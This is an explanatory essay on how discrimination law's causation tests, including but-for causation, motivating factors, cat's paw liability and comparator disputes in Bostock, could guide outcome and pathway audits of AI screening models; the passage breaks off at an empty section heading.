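# Discrimination law's tests for causation and proxies as standards for auditing AI decisions

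## Discrimination law, automated decisions and the idea of a causal audit

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and universities from basing certain decisions on a person's race, sex, age, disability or another protected attribute. In many cases, a court has to decide whether the attribute was one of the reasons for what happened. Judges developed their tests for causation with human decision-makers in mind, who have motives and can testify about them. Software now makes or shapes many of the same decisions, and researchers have found ways to trace how information travels through an AI model from input to output. In a causal audit, an auditor uses these methods to measure what led the model to its decision, then judges the result against a rule about which causes the law allows.

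A woman applies for an accounting job, a screening model gives her résumé a low score, and the employer never interviews her. The model was not given her race or sex, but it processed her name, her postcode and the name of the women's college where she took her degree. A person who read those details would know that she is a woman and might guess her race. To show that she lost the interview because of her sex, she would have to establish that the model in effect inferred her sex, or lowered her score because of a proxy for it. Under the but-for test that courts commonly apply, she would also have to show that she would otherwise have got an interview. She would need the same proof for race, and she has seen neither the model nor the other résumés.

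### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. In American employment law, the main prohibition is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court said in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) that the ultimate issue in such a case is whether the employer intentionally discriminated against the plaintiff.

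Few employers admit to discriminating, so courts usually infer it from circumstances, using an order of proof that dates from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), the plaintiff must first show that she has a protected trait, that she suffered an adverse action, that she was qualified, and that someone without the trait fared better. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for the decision, which the plaintiff can try to prove is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination. She bears the burden of persuading the court throughout. Justice Thomas has complained that the scheme has no basis in the statute and that courts find it hard to apply, but the Supreme Court declined to reconsider it in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn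 McDonnell Douglas*.

The rejected accountant could probably manage the opening stage, which the Supreme Court calls "not onerous", if she could find out who got the interviews. The harder stage comes when the employer replies that the model scored her below the cutoff. If a human manager had made the decision, she could look for contradictory witnesses or explanations that changed over time. Here the manager may sincerely believe that the score measures merit. It is also unclear whose intention would count. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, lists several candidates in its discussion of constitutional claims, including the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who chose that data, and the users. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, by Banks, Charles and two other law professors, goes further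 and calls the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" when courts apply it to building or deploying an AI system.

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks sufficient justification, whether or not there was a bad motive. The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to prohibit it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The workers won even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

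Congress wrote disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the order of proof. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Office interprets all these steps in employers' favor, but National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place.

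In a disparate impact claim, the applicant doesn't have to prove what the employer intended. She does need figures for the whole pool of applicants, and she has to show that the model caused the gap, rather than, for example, the job advertisement or the recruiter who reviewed the applications afterwards. Disparate impact therefore also involves a causal question, though one about groups. The employer's defense then concerns the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, says that what matters about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Employers may find that easy to argue if they built the model to predict performance. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* gives the example of a résumé screener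 that Amazon built but never used. In 2015 the company found that it was penalizing women. Amazon could have argued business necessity, though less convincingly once someone there knew about the bias, because correcting the tool was an obvious alternative.

Lawyers in the UK and the EU speak of direct and indirect discrimination where Americans speak of disparate treatment and disparate impact, though the tests differ in detail. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, describes the European Court of Human Rights' version. The court defines direct discrimination as a difference in treatment between people in "analogous, or relevantly similar, situations", based on an identifiable characteristic. Indirect discrimination is a disproportionately harmful effect of a general measure, whatever its author intended,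 unless the measure pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. He considers that standard open-ended and often hard to apply.

### Why deleting the attribute does not settle the matter

A guide for machine-learning researchers by the Stanford AI Lab explains that a model can easily predict a protected attribute from its other inputs. An employer's natural defense, that the model could not have used race or sex because it never received them, therefore fails. The guide describes this as the first defense that people in the field offered.

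A model can discriminate without anyone wanting it to. Banks and colleagues imagine a lender whose model predicts default and has no access to race. The model learns that people who shop at certain stores, use certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. These facts predict default partly because they reveal information about race, since segregation and unequal inherited wealth have shaped where people live and bank. Training data can also contain the prejudices of past decision-makers. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, used a program that had learned from its staff's admission decisions. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

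Removing the obvious proxies for protected traits as well may not help. After several lawsuits, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by gender, age or zip code, but the Stanford AI Lab observes that the system delivering the ads could still use such attributes to choose who sees them. The researchers Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie have also argued that withholding race from sentencing tools can make racial disparities worse.

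None of this proves that the accountant's model used her sex. The model may have used her postcode to estimate commuting time. Her college may have counted because few of its graduates in the training data had studied accounting. Or the model may have combined her name and college into something equivalent to "woman" and lowered her score for that. The inputs are the same in each case, and the score could be too. Lawyers and philosophers dispute when a neutral trait becomes a proxy, a stand-in for the protected attribute, but nearly every answer requires knowing which of these things happened.

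### Causes, interventions and mediators

Statisticians and computer scientists describe such questions using causal graphs, in which each point is a variable and each arrow means that one variable directly influences another. For the applicant, arrows run from her sex to her first name and her choice of college, and from both of those to the score. Arrows also run from her race, through residential segregation, to her postcode, and from her postcode to the score. A pathway is a series of arrows leading from an attribute to the decision.

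An intervention sets one variable and lets the variables that depend on it respond. If graduates of women's colleges get lower scores than other applicants, they may also differ in age, subject or experience, and comparing the scores does not reveal which difference mattered. An intervention changes the variable independently of those other traits. In one experiment that the Stanford AI Lab cites, Datta and colleagues launched 1,000 fresh web browsers, randomly split them into two groups, and set the gender in Google's ad settings to male for one group and female for the other. All the browsers then visited the same 100 employment websites. On a newspaper's site afterwards, Google showed the "male" browsers an ad for a career-change service 1,816 times and the "female" browsers 311 times. Since the groups differed only by the gender setting and by chance, the setting is the likely cause.

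A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as what an applicant's score would have been if one thing about her had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Discrimination lawyers use a similar idea when they look for a comparator, a similarly situated person who lacks the trait at issue. It is hard to say whether anyone can coherently change a person's race or sex and hold the rest fixed, but it is easy to change the words on a résumé.

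The browser experiment also has a limit. Zuiderveen Borgesius, who discusses it too, remarks that nobody could tell why the simulated women saw fewer of the ads. The explanation lay somewhere between the setting and the ad, in a part of the system the researchers could not see. A variable in that position, one through which a cause acts on an outcome, is a mediator. The part of the effect that passes through a chosen mediator is the indirect effect and the remainder is the direct effect. (These terms have nothing to do with direct and indirect discrimination, although the words are the same.)

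### The parts of a neural network

Most recent AI models are neural networks, which are essentially long chains of arithmetic. The software first turns the input, here a résumé, into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network combines the numbers it receives, using weights fixed during training, and passes new numbers to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every résumé, while the weights stay the same. The last layer produces the output, in this case a score.

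The model's activations may encode things that the résumé never states, such as the applicant's probable sex. Researchers call such a pattern of activations an internal representation. Because it sits between input and output, it can act as a mediator. An analyst with access to the model can intervene on it directly by overwriting some of the activations partway through and letting the remaining layers finish the calculation, which nobody can do to a hiring manager.

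Suppose the cutoff is 60 and the accountant scored 57. The analyst swaps her college for a coeducational one of equal standing and the score rises to 62, so the college lowered her score by five points and kept her from getting an interview. Next, the analyst restores the original résumé and replaces only the activations that encode sex, using their values from the coeducational version. If the score is now 61, four of the five points were due to the model's inference about her sex. If it stays near 57, the college lowered her score for some other reason. The method depends on correctly identifying the activations that encode sex, which is difficult.

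### Auditing outcomes and auditing pathways

Most audits of automated decisions compare results across groups without examining the inside of the model. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed 75 federal and state bills from 2022 to 2024 and found that rules about outputs were the most common way of tackling AI bias.

The best-known measure is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of people selected by the number who applied. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example* describes an employer that selects 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 50 female applicants.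 The rates are 0.40 and 0.60. Four-fifths of 0.60 is 0.48, so the men's rate is below the threshold.

The rule is only a rough guide. With a tenth as many people, 4 of 10 men and 3 of 5 women, the ratio is still 0.67, but selecting one more man would raise it to 0.83, above the threshold. Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Under their "bottom line" approach, the agencies ordinarily will not examine the components of a selection process that shows no adverse impact overall, so a screening model that favored one group could escape notice if later interviews evened out the totals. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools. The guidelines were still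 in effect in June 2026, but the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

That proposal is part of a wider retreat from disparate impact, which has made the question of pathways pressing. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the EEOC have dropped it, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission has too. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel counts even facially neutral action as intentional discrimination when its purpose is racial, so someone who deliberately picks a proxy for race should still be liable.

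An outcome audit checks whether a system selects some groups less often than others. Auditors can also compare how often it makes mistakes about each group. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts, does not take skin color as an input, yet Angwin and colleagues found in 2016 that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Such a finding can be reason enough to change a system, but it does not show how the difference arose. A remedy aimed at outcomes does not require knowing the cause. For example, when the US government sued Meta in 2022 over how its algorithms distributed housing ads by race, the company agreed to add a second system that rebalances the results.

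A pathway audit instead measures how much of a decision ran through each route from input to output, and checks whether the rule forbids any of those routes. That is closer to what the accountant wants to know. A model might subtract points for a women's college and add points for some other trait that women have more often, and so select men and women at equal rates and pass the four-fifths rule. But if the accountant had attended the college and lacked the other trait, she would still have lost her interview because of her sex. The balanced totals would not defeat her claim, since the Supreme Court reads Title VII as protecting individuals rather than groups.

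The two audits can also disagree in the other direction. A model that scores applicants only on a timed bookkeeping test may not represent anyone's race at all and still select one group at half the rate of another. An outcome audit would flag the model, but a pathway audit would find no causal path through race. The employer's liability for disparate impact would depend largely on whether the job calls for fast bookkeeping.

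## But-for causation in discrimination law

Title VII forbids employers to treat people worse "because of" their race, sex or another protected attribute, and much of the law on causation comes from arguments about those two words. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the US Supreme Court interpreted them as requiring but-for causation, which means that the outcome would not have happened without the factor. A court applies the test by imagining one change at a time and asking whether the outcome would change. Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* points out that other American statutes also define discrimination in causal terms.

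The Court described this as a potentially "sweeping" standard, because events often have several but-for causes. Its example was a car accident in which the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn. The cars would not have collided if either driver had avoided their mistake. Each mistake is therefore a but-for cause, and neither is less of a cause because the other exists.

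In *Bostock* itself, three employers had allegedly fired workers for being gay or transgender. Clayton County fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, soon after he joined a gay softball league. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion, imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and whom the employer regards as identical, except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, he would have kept his job as a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause. His attraction to men is another. (The example keeps his attraction to men fixed, rather than his attraction to his own sex, and critics dispute that choice.)

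An employer therefore cannot avoid liability just by naming another factor that contributed to the decision. Suppose that the accountant who scored 57, three points below the cutoff, lost four points because the model inferred that she was a woman and six because of a gap in her employment. Removing either deduction alone would have got her the interview. The employer could truthfully say that the gap lowered her score more, but her sex would still be a but-for cause. Nor can responsibility for the rejection be split 60% to the gap and 40% to her sex, since each was necessary for the whole result.

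According to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Test for Other Job Bias Claims Clarified in LGBT Decision* (2020), scholars complained that some courts were wrongly requiring the protected trait to be the sole cause. *Because of Bostock*, an essay by a Yale law student, finds a similar mistake in the *McDonnell Douglas* order of proof, which requires the plaintiff to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. The accountant's employment gap was a genuine reason she lost the interview, so an employer could honestly cite it even though she also lost the interview because of her sex. The essay argues that litigants can use *Bostock* to overturn the framework, though the Supreme Court has so far left it in place.

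### The standard under each statute

Since 1991, Title VII plaintiffs have also been able to establish liability more easily, by showing that a protected trait was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors motivated it too. The standard grew out of *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in which an accounting firm had put off a woman's bid for partnership partly because of sex stereotypes and partly because of complaints about how she treated staff. The Supreme Court allowed such an employer to escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress weakened that defense in 1991. An employer that proves the defense is still liable, and a court can issue a declaration or an injunction and make the employer pay legal fees. But the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire, promote or reinstate the plaintiff.

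The Supreme Court has refused to extend the motivating-factor standard to several other claims. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), it held that a worker suing under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act must prove that age was a but-for cause, because Congress had added the easier standard to Title VII but not to the age statute. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), it required but-for causation for retaliation claims under Title VII, because the motivating-factor provision lists the traits that Title VII protects but does not mention retaliation against people who complain. *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) concerned section 1981, an 1866 law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens and so applies to loans as well as jobs. A Black entrepreneur's company had sued Comcast for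 declining to carry its television channels. The Court held that a plaintiff suing under section 1981 must allege, and ultimately prove, but-for causation.

A differently worded statute can therefore lead to a different causation test. Back and Cole (2021), in *Potential Application of Bostock v. Clayton County to Other Civil Rights Statutes*, trace the result in *Bostock* to Title VII's text and its but-for standard. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (2020) highlighted *Babb v. Wilkie* alongside *Bostock* in a summary of the 2020 decisions. *Babb* concerned a separate provision for federal employees, which requires that personnel actions be "free from any discrimination based on age".

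The Court's example in *Babb* resembles an automated screening system. Two employees are competing for a promotion. On legitimate factors, the 35-year-old scores 90 and the 55-year-old scores 85. The employer then takes five points from anyone over 40, which reduces the older employee to 80, and promotes the younger one. The younger employee would have won anyway, so age is a but-for cause of the deduction but not of the promotion. The Court held that causing the deduction is enough to violate the federal provision. However, the older employee cannot get back pay or reinstatement without showing that age changed the final decision.

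| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | If the employer would have decided the same way anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, discrimination | The trait was a motivating factor | Liable, but owes no damages and need not hire or reinstate |
| Title VII, retaliation | But-for cause of the decision | Not liable |
| Age, private employer | But-for cause of the decision | Not liable |
| Section 1981, race in contracts | But-for cause of the decision | Not liable |
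| Age, federal agency | But-for cause of worse treatment while deciding | Liable, but owes no back pay or reinstatement |

The 2025 decision in *Ames* did not change these standards. The Court held that plaintiffs from majority groups do not need to produce extra evidence at the opening stage.

### But-for cause and intent

American disparate treatment cases require intent as well as but-for causation. The US Supreme Court said in *Bostock* that the difference in treatment must be intentional, but it does not have to be hostile. The Court compared an employer with a further goal to someone who burns down a neighbor's house to improve the view, which is still arson. It also relied on *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which an employer made women pay more than men into a pension fund because women tend to live longer. The employer had a financial reason and may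 have had no ill will toward women, but it deliberately set contributions by sex.

Plaintiffs who rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection have to show more. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly benefited men. The Court upheld it because the legislature, although it knew what the effect would be, had not adopted the preference for the purpose of disadvantaging women.

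British courts have taken the opposite approach. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay 75p while his wife got in free. The council wanted to help people whose incomes had fallen on retirement, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found direct discrimination by three votes to two. Lord Bridge's test was whether the man would have received the same treatment as his wife but for his sex, and he plainly would have. Lord Griffiths, dissenting, thought the council charged the man because he was not a pensioner and could presumably afford to pay.

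Lord Goff had explained why motive is ignored a year earlier, in a case about Birmingham's grammar schools. The city had more places for boys than for girls, so girls needed higher marks to get in. He observed that if motive were a defense, an employer could justify turning women away by citing customer preference or a wish to save money. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) confirms that direct discrimination in the UK requires but-for causation, not intention, and adds that the law is very similar in Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and South Africa.

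Mr. James might also have won under an American-style statute, since the council knowingly adopted a rule that depended on sex, much like the employer in *Manhart*. The two approaches differ more when nobody chose the rule. If a model learns by itself to give women lower scores, an American plaintiff has to show that someone intended it, while a British plaintiff can focus on what determined the score.

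Not all British judges find the but-for test helpful, however. In *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that a Jewish school had directly discriminated on racial grounds when it refused to admit a boy because the Orthodox authorities did not recognize his mother's conversion. Lord Phillips stressed that he was not criticizing the school morally. He called the but-for test unhelpful and preferred to ask which facts the decision-maker had treated as decisive. Often those facts are obvious from the rule itself, but if they are not, the court has to explore the decision-maker's mental processes. He gave the example of a shopkeeper who tells a fat black man, "I do not serve people like you." A court would have to examine the shopkeeper's thinking to learn whether he objected to the man's weight or his race, but why he objected would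 not matter.

A screening model raises the same problem as the shopkeeper example, but there is no person's mind to examine. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) says that judges have decided cases about mental processes intuitively, leaving no clear test to apply to a machine. Lord Phillips's version of the question seems easier to adapt, because an auditor can investigate which facts determined a score without deciding whether software has motives. The answer matters because British and EU law rarely allow an employer to justify direct discrimination, unlike indirect discrimination, and *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) argues that some common forms of algorithmic bias might be direct discrimination.

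### When either of two causes was enough

The but-for test gives a strange answer when either of two factors would have produced the outcome on its own. Suppose a warehouse manager refuses to hire anyone over 50 and also refuses to hire anyone without a forklift license. A 55-year-old with no license applies, and the manager turns him down on both grounds. The manager would still have rejected him for lacking a license if he had been younger, and for his age if he had had a license. Neither factor is therefore a but-for cause of the rejection, although together they fully explain it. Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination.

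The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that were actually present and together were enough to produce the outcome. For the warehouse applicant, one such set consists of his age and the manager's refusal to hire people over 50, which together guaranteed his rejection. Without his age, the manager's refusal would not rule him out, so his age was a cause. By the same reasoning, his lack of a license was also a cause.

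Wright's test requires knowing how the decision happened. If the manager checked licenses first and threw the application away before reading the date of birth, the age rule did not exclude the applicant, though it would have been enough to do so. The outcome and the answers to the but-for test are the same in both versions of the story, so an investigator can only tell them apart by finding out which steps the manager carried out.

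American courts have not settled how to treat such cases. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), which *Bostock* cites, the Supreme Court required but-for causation where a man had died after taking heroin and several other drugs. It acknowledged that courts sometimes make an exception when each of two causes was enough to produce the result, but it did not decide whether to accept that exception, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed him. Under *Gross*, the warehouse applicant would probably lose. If the manager's rule had excluded women instead of people over 50, a woman without a license could have used Title VII's motivating-factor standard and won a declaration and her legal fees. *Not the Standard You're Looking For* (Krishnamurthi, 2022) argues that but-for causation is the wrong standard for discrimination law, and cases like this one are a good reason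 to take that view seriously.

### A biased report and an unbiased decision-maker

Discrimination can also affect a decision made by someone who is not prejudiced. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. His supervisor resented his military duties and asked a co-worker to help her "get rid of him". The supervisor gave Staub a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, according to him, did not exist. Her boss, who was also hostile to his service, later told the head of human resources that Staub had ignored the warning. The head of human resources, who had nothing against reservists, looked through his file and fired him.

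Lawyers call this a cat's paw case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire. Staub sued under a statute that forbids employers to penalize military service and, like Title VII, uses the words "motivating factor". The Court rejected the hospital's argument that it was liable only if the person who made the decision was biased. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor who is hostile to military service acts on that hostility, intending to cause an adverse employment action, and the act is a proximate cause of that action, meaning one with a reasonably direct connection to the harm. The independent judgment of the person who makes the final decision does not break the connection, because an injury can have several proximate causes.

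In causal graph terms, the supervisors' hostility affected the dismissal through two mediators, the warning and the later accusation. The employer can be liable even if no direct path runs from the hostility to the final decision-maker. But the Court would not have accepted the chain if the supervisors had written a biased report without meaning to get Staub fired. Discrimination might then have been a "causal factor" in his dismissal, but the Court thought it "a considerable stretch" to call it a motivating one. Justice Alito argued for a narrower rule, under which the person who makes the decision must have the motive, unless the employer has in effect delegated the decision to the biased person.

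The rule applies fairly easily when the biased party is a person and the neutral one is a model. Suppose an employer uses software that relies on performance ratings to choose whom to lay off. A supervisor who lowers a woman's rating because of her sex, hoping that the software will select her, is doing what Staub's supervisors did, with the software in place of the head of human resources.

*Staub* is harder to apply to bias in training data. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) describes a hiring model that learns to recognize applicants who resemble employees with good reviews and quick promotions. If the managers who wrote those reviews favored men, the model will tend to favor men too. The managers' bias still helps cause the decision, as in *Staub*, but the element of intent is missing because they never meant to keep a particular applicant out and had probably never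 heard of her. Kelly-Lyth notes that in the UK, an employee affected by a manager's bias can claim direct discrimination even if the bias was unconscious, so a plaintiff there may have less to prove.

In the remaining case, a biased screening model passes its scores to an unbiased recruiter, or to a final ranking step that only sorts them. The causal part of *Staub* still applies. The Court refused to excuse employers merely because someone investigated independently. A biased report can remain a causal factor if the investigator considers it without establishing that the decision was entirely justified apart from it. A recruiter who glances at a résumé after seeing a low score has done little to establish that. But a screening model has no hostility or intent, so the plaintiff must look for intent in the people who built or used it. The Court's definition of intent may help, since it includes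 believing that a consequence is substantially certain. An employer that keeps using a screener after learning that it marks women down might meet that definition, though under *Feeney* such knowledge would not be enough for a constitutional claim.

### What an auditor has to measure

For claims under *Gross*, *Nassar* or *Comcast*, an auditor has to show that the alleged cause changed the decision. Finding that a model represents an applicant's age, or even that her age lowered her score, is not enough. The auditor has to remove the effect of age and follow the new score through the cutoff and any later steps to see whether the applicant would have succeeded. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, the auditor also needs the other applicants' scores.

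Some models, including many language models, can give different answers to the same input, which complicates the test. The philosophical paper *How I Would have been Differently Treated* proposes that a process discriminates against a person only if they would have had a different probability of the same treatment if they had belonged to another group. Suppose a model rejects the accountant in 45 of 100 runs, but in 30 of 100 when her résumé is changed to a man's. This meets the paper's condition. But her actual rejection came from a single run. If we assume that being a man never turns an acceptance into a rejection, then 15 of the 45 rejections depended on her sex. The chance that hers was one of them is one third, but a civil plaintiff normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not.

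A changed score can be enough under *Babb*, and it may also support a motivating-factor claim under Title VII. If the accountant had scored 51 after losing four points for her sex, she would have fallen short of 60 even without the deduction. The employer could use that to avoid damages but not liability. She would still have to persuade a court that a deduction inside a model counts as a motive, and employers will probably contest this, given the distinction in *Staub* between causal and motivating factors.

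To find a contributing factor in an overdetermined decision, an auditor has to change more than one thing at a time. Changing only the warehouse applicant's age, or only his license, would not change the decision, so both would look irrelevant. If the auditor first gives him a license and then varies his age, the decision changes with his age, which reveals the age rule. To establish that the rule operated in his case, the auditor also needs evidence of the steps that led to the decision.

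A but-for comparison can also remove the algorithm instead of the protected attribute. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua) suggests comparing the total effect of an attribute such as sex on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's predictions. If being a woman reduced the chance of an interview by 10 percentage points under human recruiters and reduces it by 15 under the model, the model has increased the disadvantage by 5 points. This comparison would help a regulator decide whether an employer should have adopted the system, but it would be a poor test of whether the system discriminates. A model that exactly reproduced the recruiters' discrimination would score zero, even though women would still be losing interviews because of their sex.

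## What it means to change a person's race or sex and hold the rest fixed

The but-for test requires a comparator who differs from the plaintiff only in the protected attribute, but it is hard to decide what else must stay the same. In *Bostock*, the majority and the dissent chose different comparators and reached opposite conclusions about the same dismissal.

### Two comparators for Gerald Bostock

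The employers objected that comparing Bostock with a woman attracted to men, as Justice Gorsuch did, changes both his sex and his sexual orientation. They wanted to hold his orientation fixed and compare him with a lesbian. His employer would have fired her too, so on that comparison his sex made no difference. *Text Is Not Enough*, a law review article, observes that Gorsuch and Justice Alito, who dissented, each thought his own comparator correctly applied the statute's text.

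In his dissent in the US Supreme Court, Alito wrote that the majority "loads the dice" because an employer who objects to homosexuality does not see a gay man and a straight woman as identical apart from their sex. He described this as a possible "battle of labels", since the two employees differ in one way if the employer objects to "attraction to men" but in two if it objects to "homosexuality". To show which label was right, he added a lesbian and a straight man to the example. The employer fires the gay man and the lesbian and keeps the other two. Those it fires share an orientation but not a sex, so Alito concluded that orientation was the real motive.

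Gorsuch answered the employers with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. Nobody doubts that this employer discriminates by sex when it rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic. But it could say that it is rejecting her for defying 1950s gender roles. If we hold that trait fixed, her comparator is a man who wants to be a secretary, and the employer would reject him too. Alito's method also seems to clear this employer, since the mechanics and secretaries it rejects share a defiance of gender roles, not a sex. Alito could reply that the employer has to know an applicant's sex to apply the mechanics rule, whereas an employer could ask gay applicants to tick a box and reject them without learning their sex. Gorsuch thought this made no difference, because any explanation of who should tick the box has to mention sex.

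The Court's instruction to change one thing at a time cannot resolve this dispute, because the dispute is about what counts as one thing. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, call the but-for test inherently ambiguous. The majority's comparator is now the law for sexual orientation and transgender status, but it does not settle how an auditor should treat a women's college or a career gap.

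### The objection that there is no isolated attribute to switch

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu think that the same problem affects every attempt to measure the effect of race or sex alone. Statisticians had already worried that no experimenter can change a person's race, and that nearly everything else about the person develops after it is fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, regards that as a practical difficulty with practical solutions. In the 1984 comedy sketch that gave her article its title, Murphy, who is Black, puts on white makeup, and a bank promptly lends him $50,000 without collateral. Her own objection concerns what race is. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reconstruct the argument in much the following way, up to the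 last step:

1. On the causal view, someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race caused the worse treatment.
2. A variable can be a cause in a causal graph only if an intervention can change it separately from the other variables. This requirement is called modularity.
3. Race is a social category. It consists partly of facts about how a society treats and regards people, such as where they tend to live, which schools they attend and what others assume about them.
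4. If an intervention holds those facts fixed, it leaves part of the person's race in place. If it changes them too, it is not an intervention on one isolated variable.
5. Race therefore has no isolated effect to measure. Anyone who decides which facts to change and which to hold fixed is already deciding what counts as discrimination.

Mossé and colleagues illustrate modularity with colors. Nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade, for example from crimson to cyan, so it makes no sense to ask what effect an object's color has on its shade. According to the objection, how race affects a person's social position is partly a question of this kind.

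Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the same argument about sex. In the 1970s, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The computer scientist Judea Pearl diagrams this case with arrows from sex to choice of department and from both to admission, and treats only the direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. He assumes that sex is separate from its influence on people's choices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

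Kohler-Hausmann supports her view of race by comparing race with freckles. An employer who dislikes freckles is irrational, but legislatures have not banned discrimination based on freckles. They banned racial discrimination because slavery, segregation and much else gave skin color its social meaning. Hu makes a similar point in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019). Researchers compare employers' responses to the names Greg and Jamal, but not to Katie and Claire, although employers might prefer one of those names too.

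This explains well why the law singles out race, but it is weaker as an argument that race cannot cause a decision. A judge can accept all of that history and still ask whether an employer would have called Jamal if his name had been Greg. Kohler-Hausmann denies that such comparisons isolate the effect of race, though not that they can be evidence of discrimination. She instead defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. She leaves open which ways are objectionable, so a court could not yet use her definition as a test. The most persuasive part of the argument is its last step, that the choice of what to hold fixed is a moral one.

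### Audit and correspondence studies

The main experiments of this kind are audit studies, in which researchers send matched people to deal with real decision-makers, and correspondence studies, which use paper applications instead. Kohler-Hausmann describes an audit study by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman in which testers bargained for new cars. The testers were all 28 to 32 years old, had three or four years of higher education, wore similar "yuppie" clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. In the best-known correspondence study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Mossé and colleagues report that the white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and that a better résumé helped those applicants more. As in the experiment with Google's ads, random assignment makes it unlikely that other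 differences explain the gap.

However, making two applicants equal is harder than it looks. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a researcher who lists a high school diploma on both a Black and a white applicant's résumé. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, so an employer may assume that the Black applicant's diploma is worth less. The researcher could specify a mostly white school for both, but would then be testing how employers treat an unusual Black applicant. Kohler-Hausmann also imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. If employers reject the man more often, whether that is sex discrimination depends on what we think employers may fairly expect people to wear.

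### Replies to the objection

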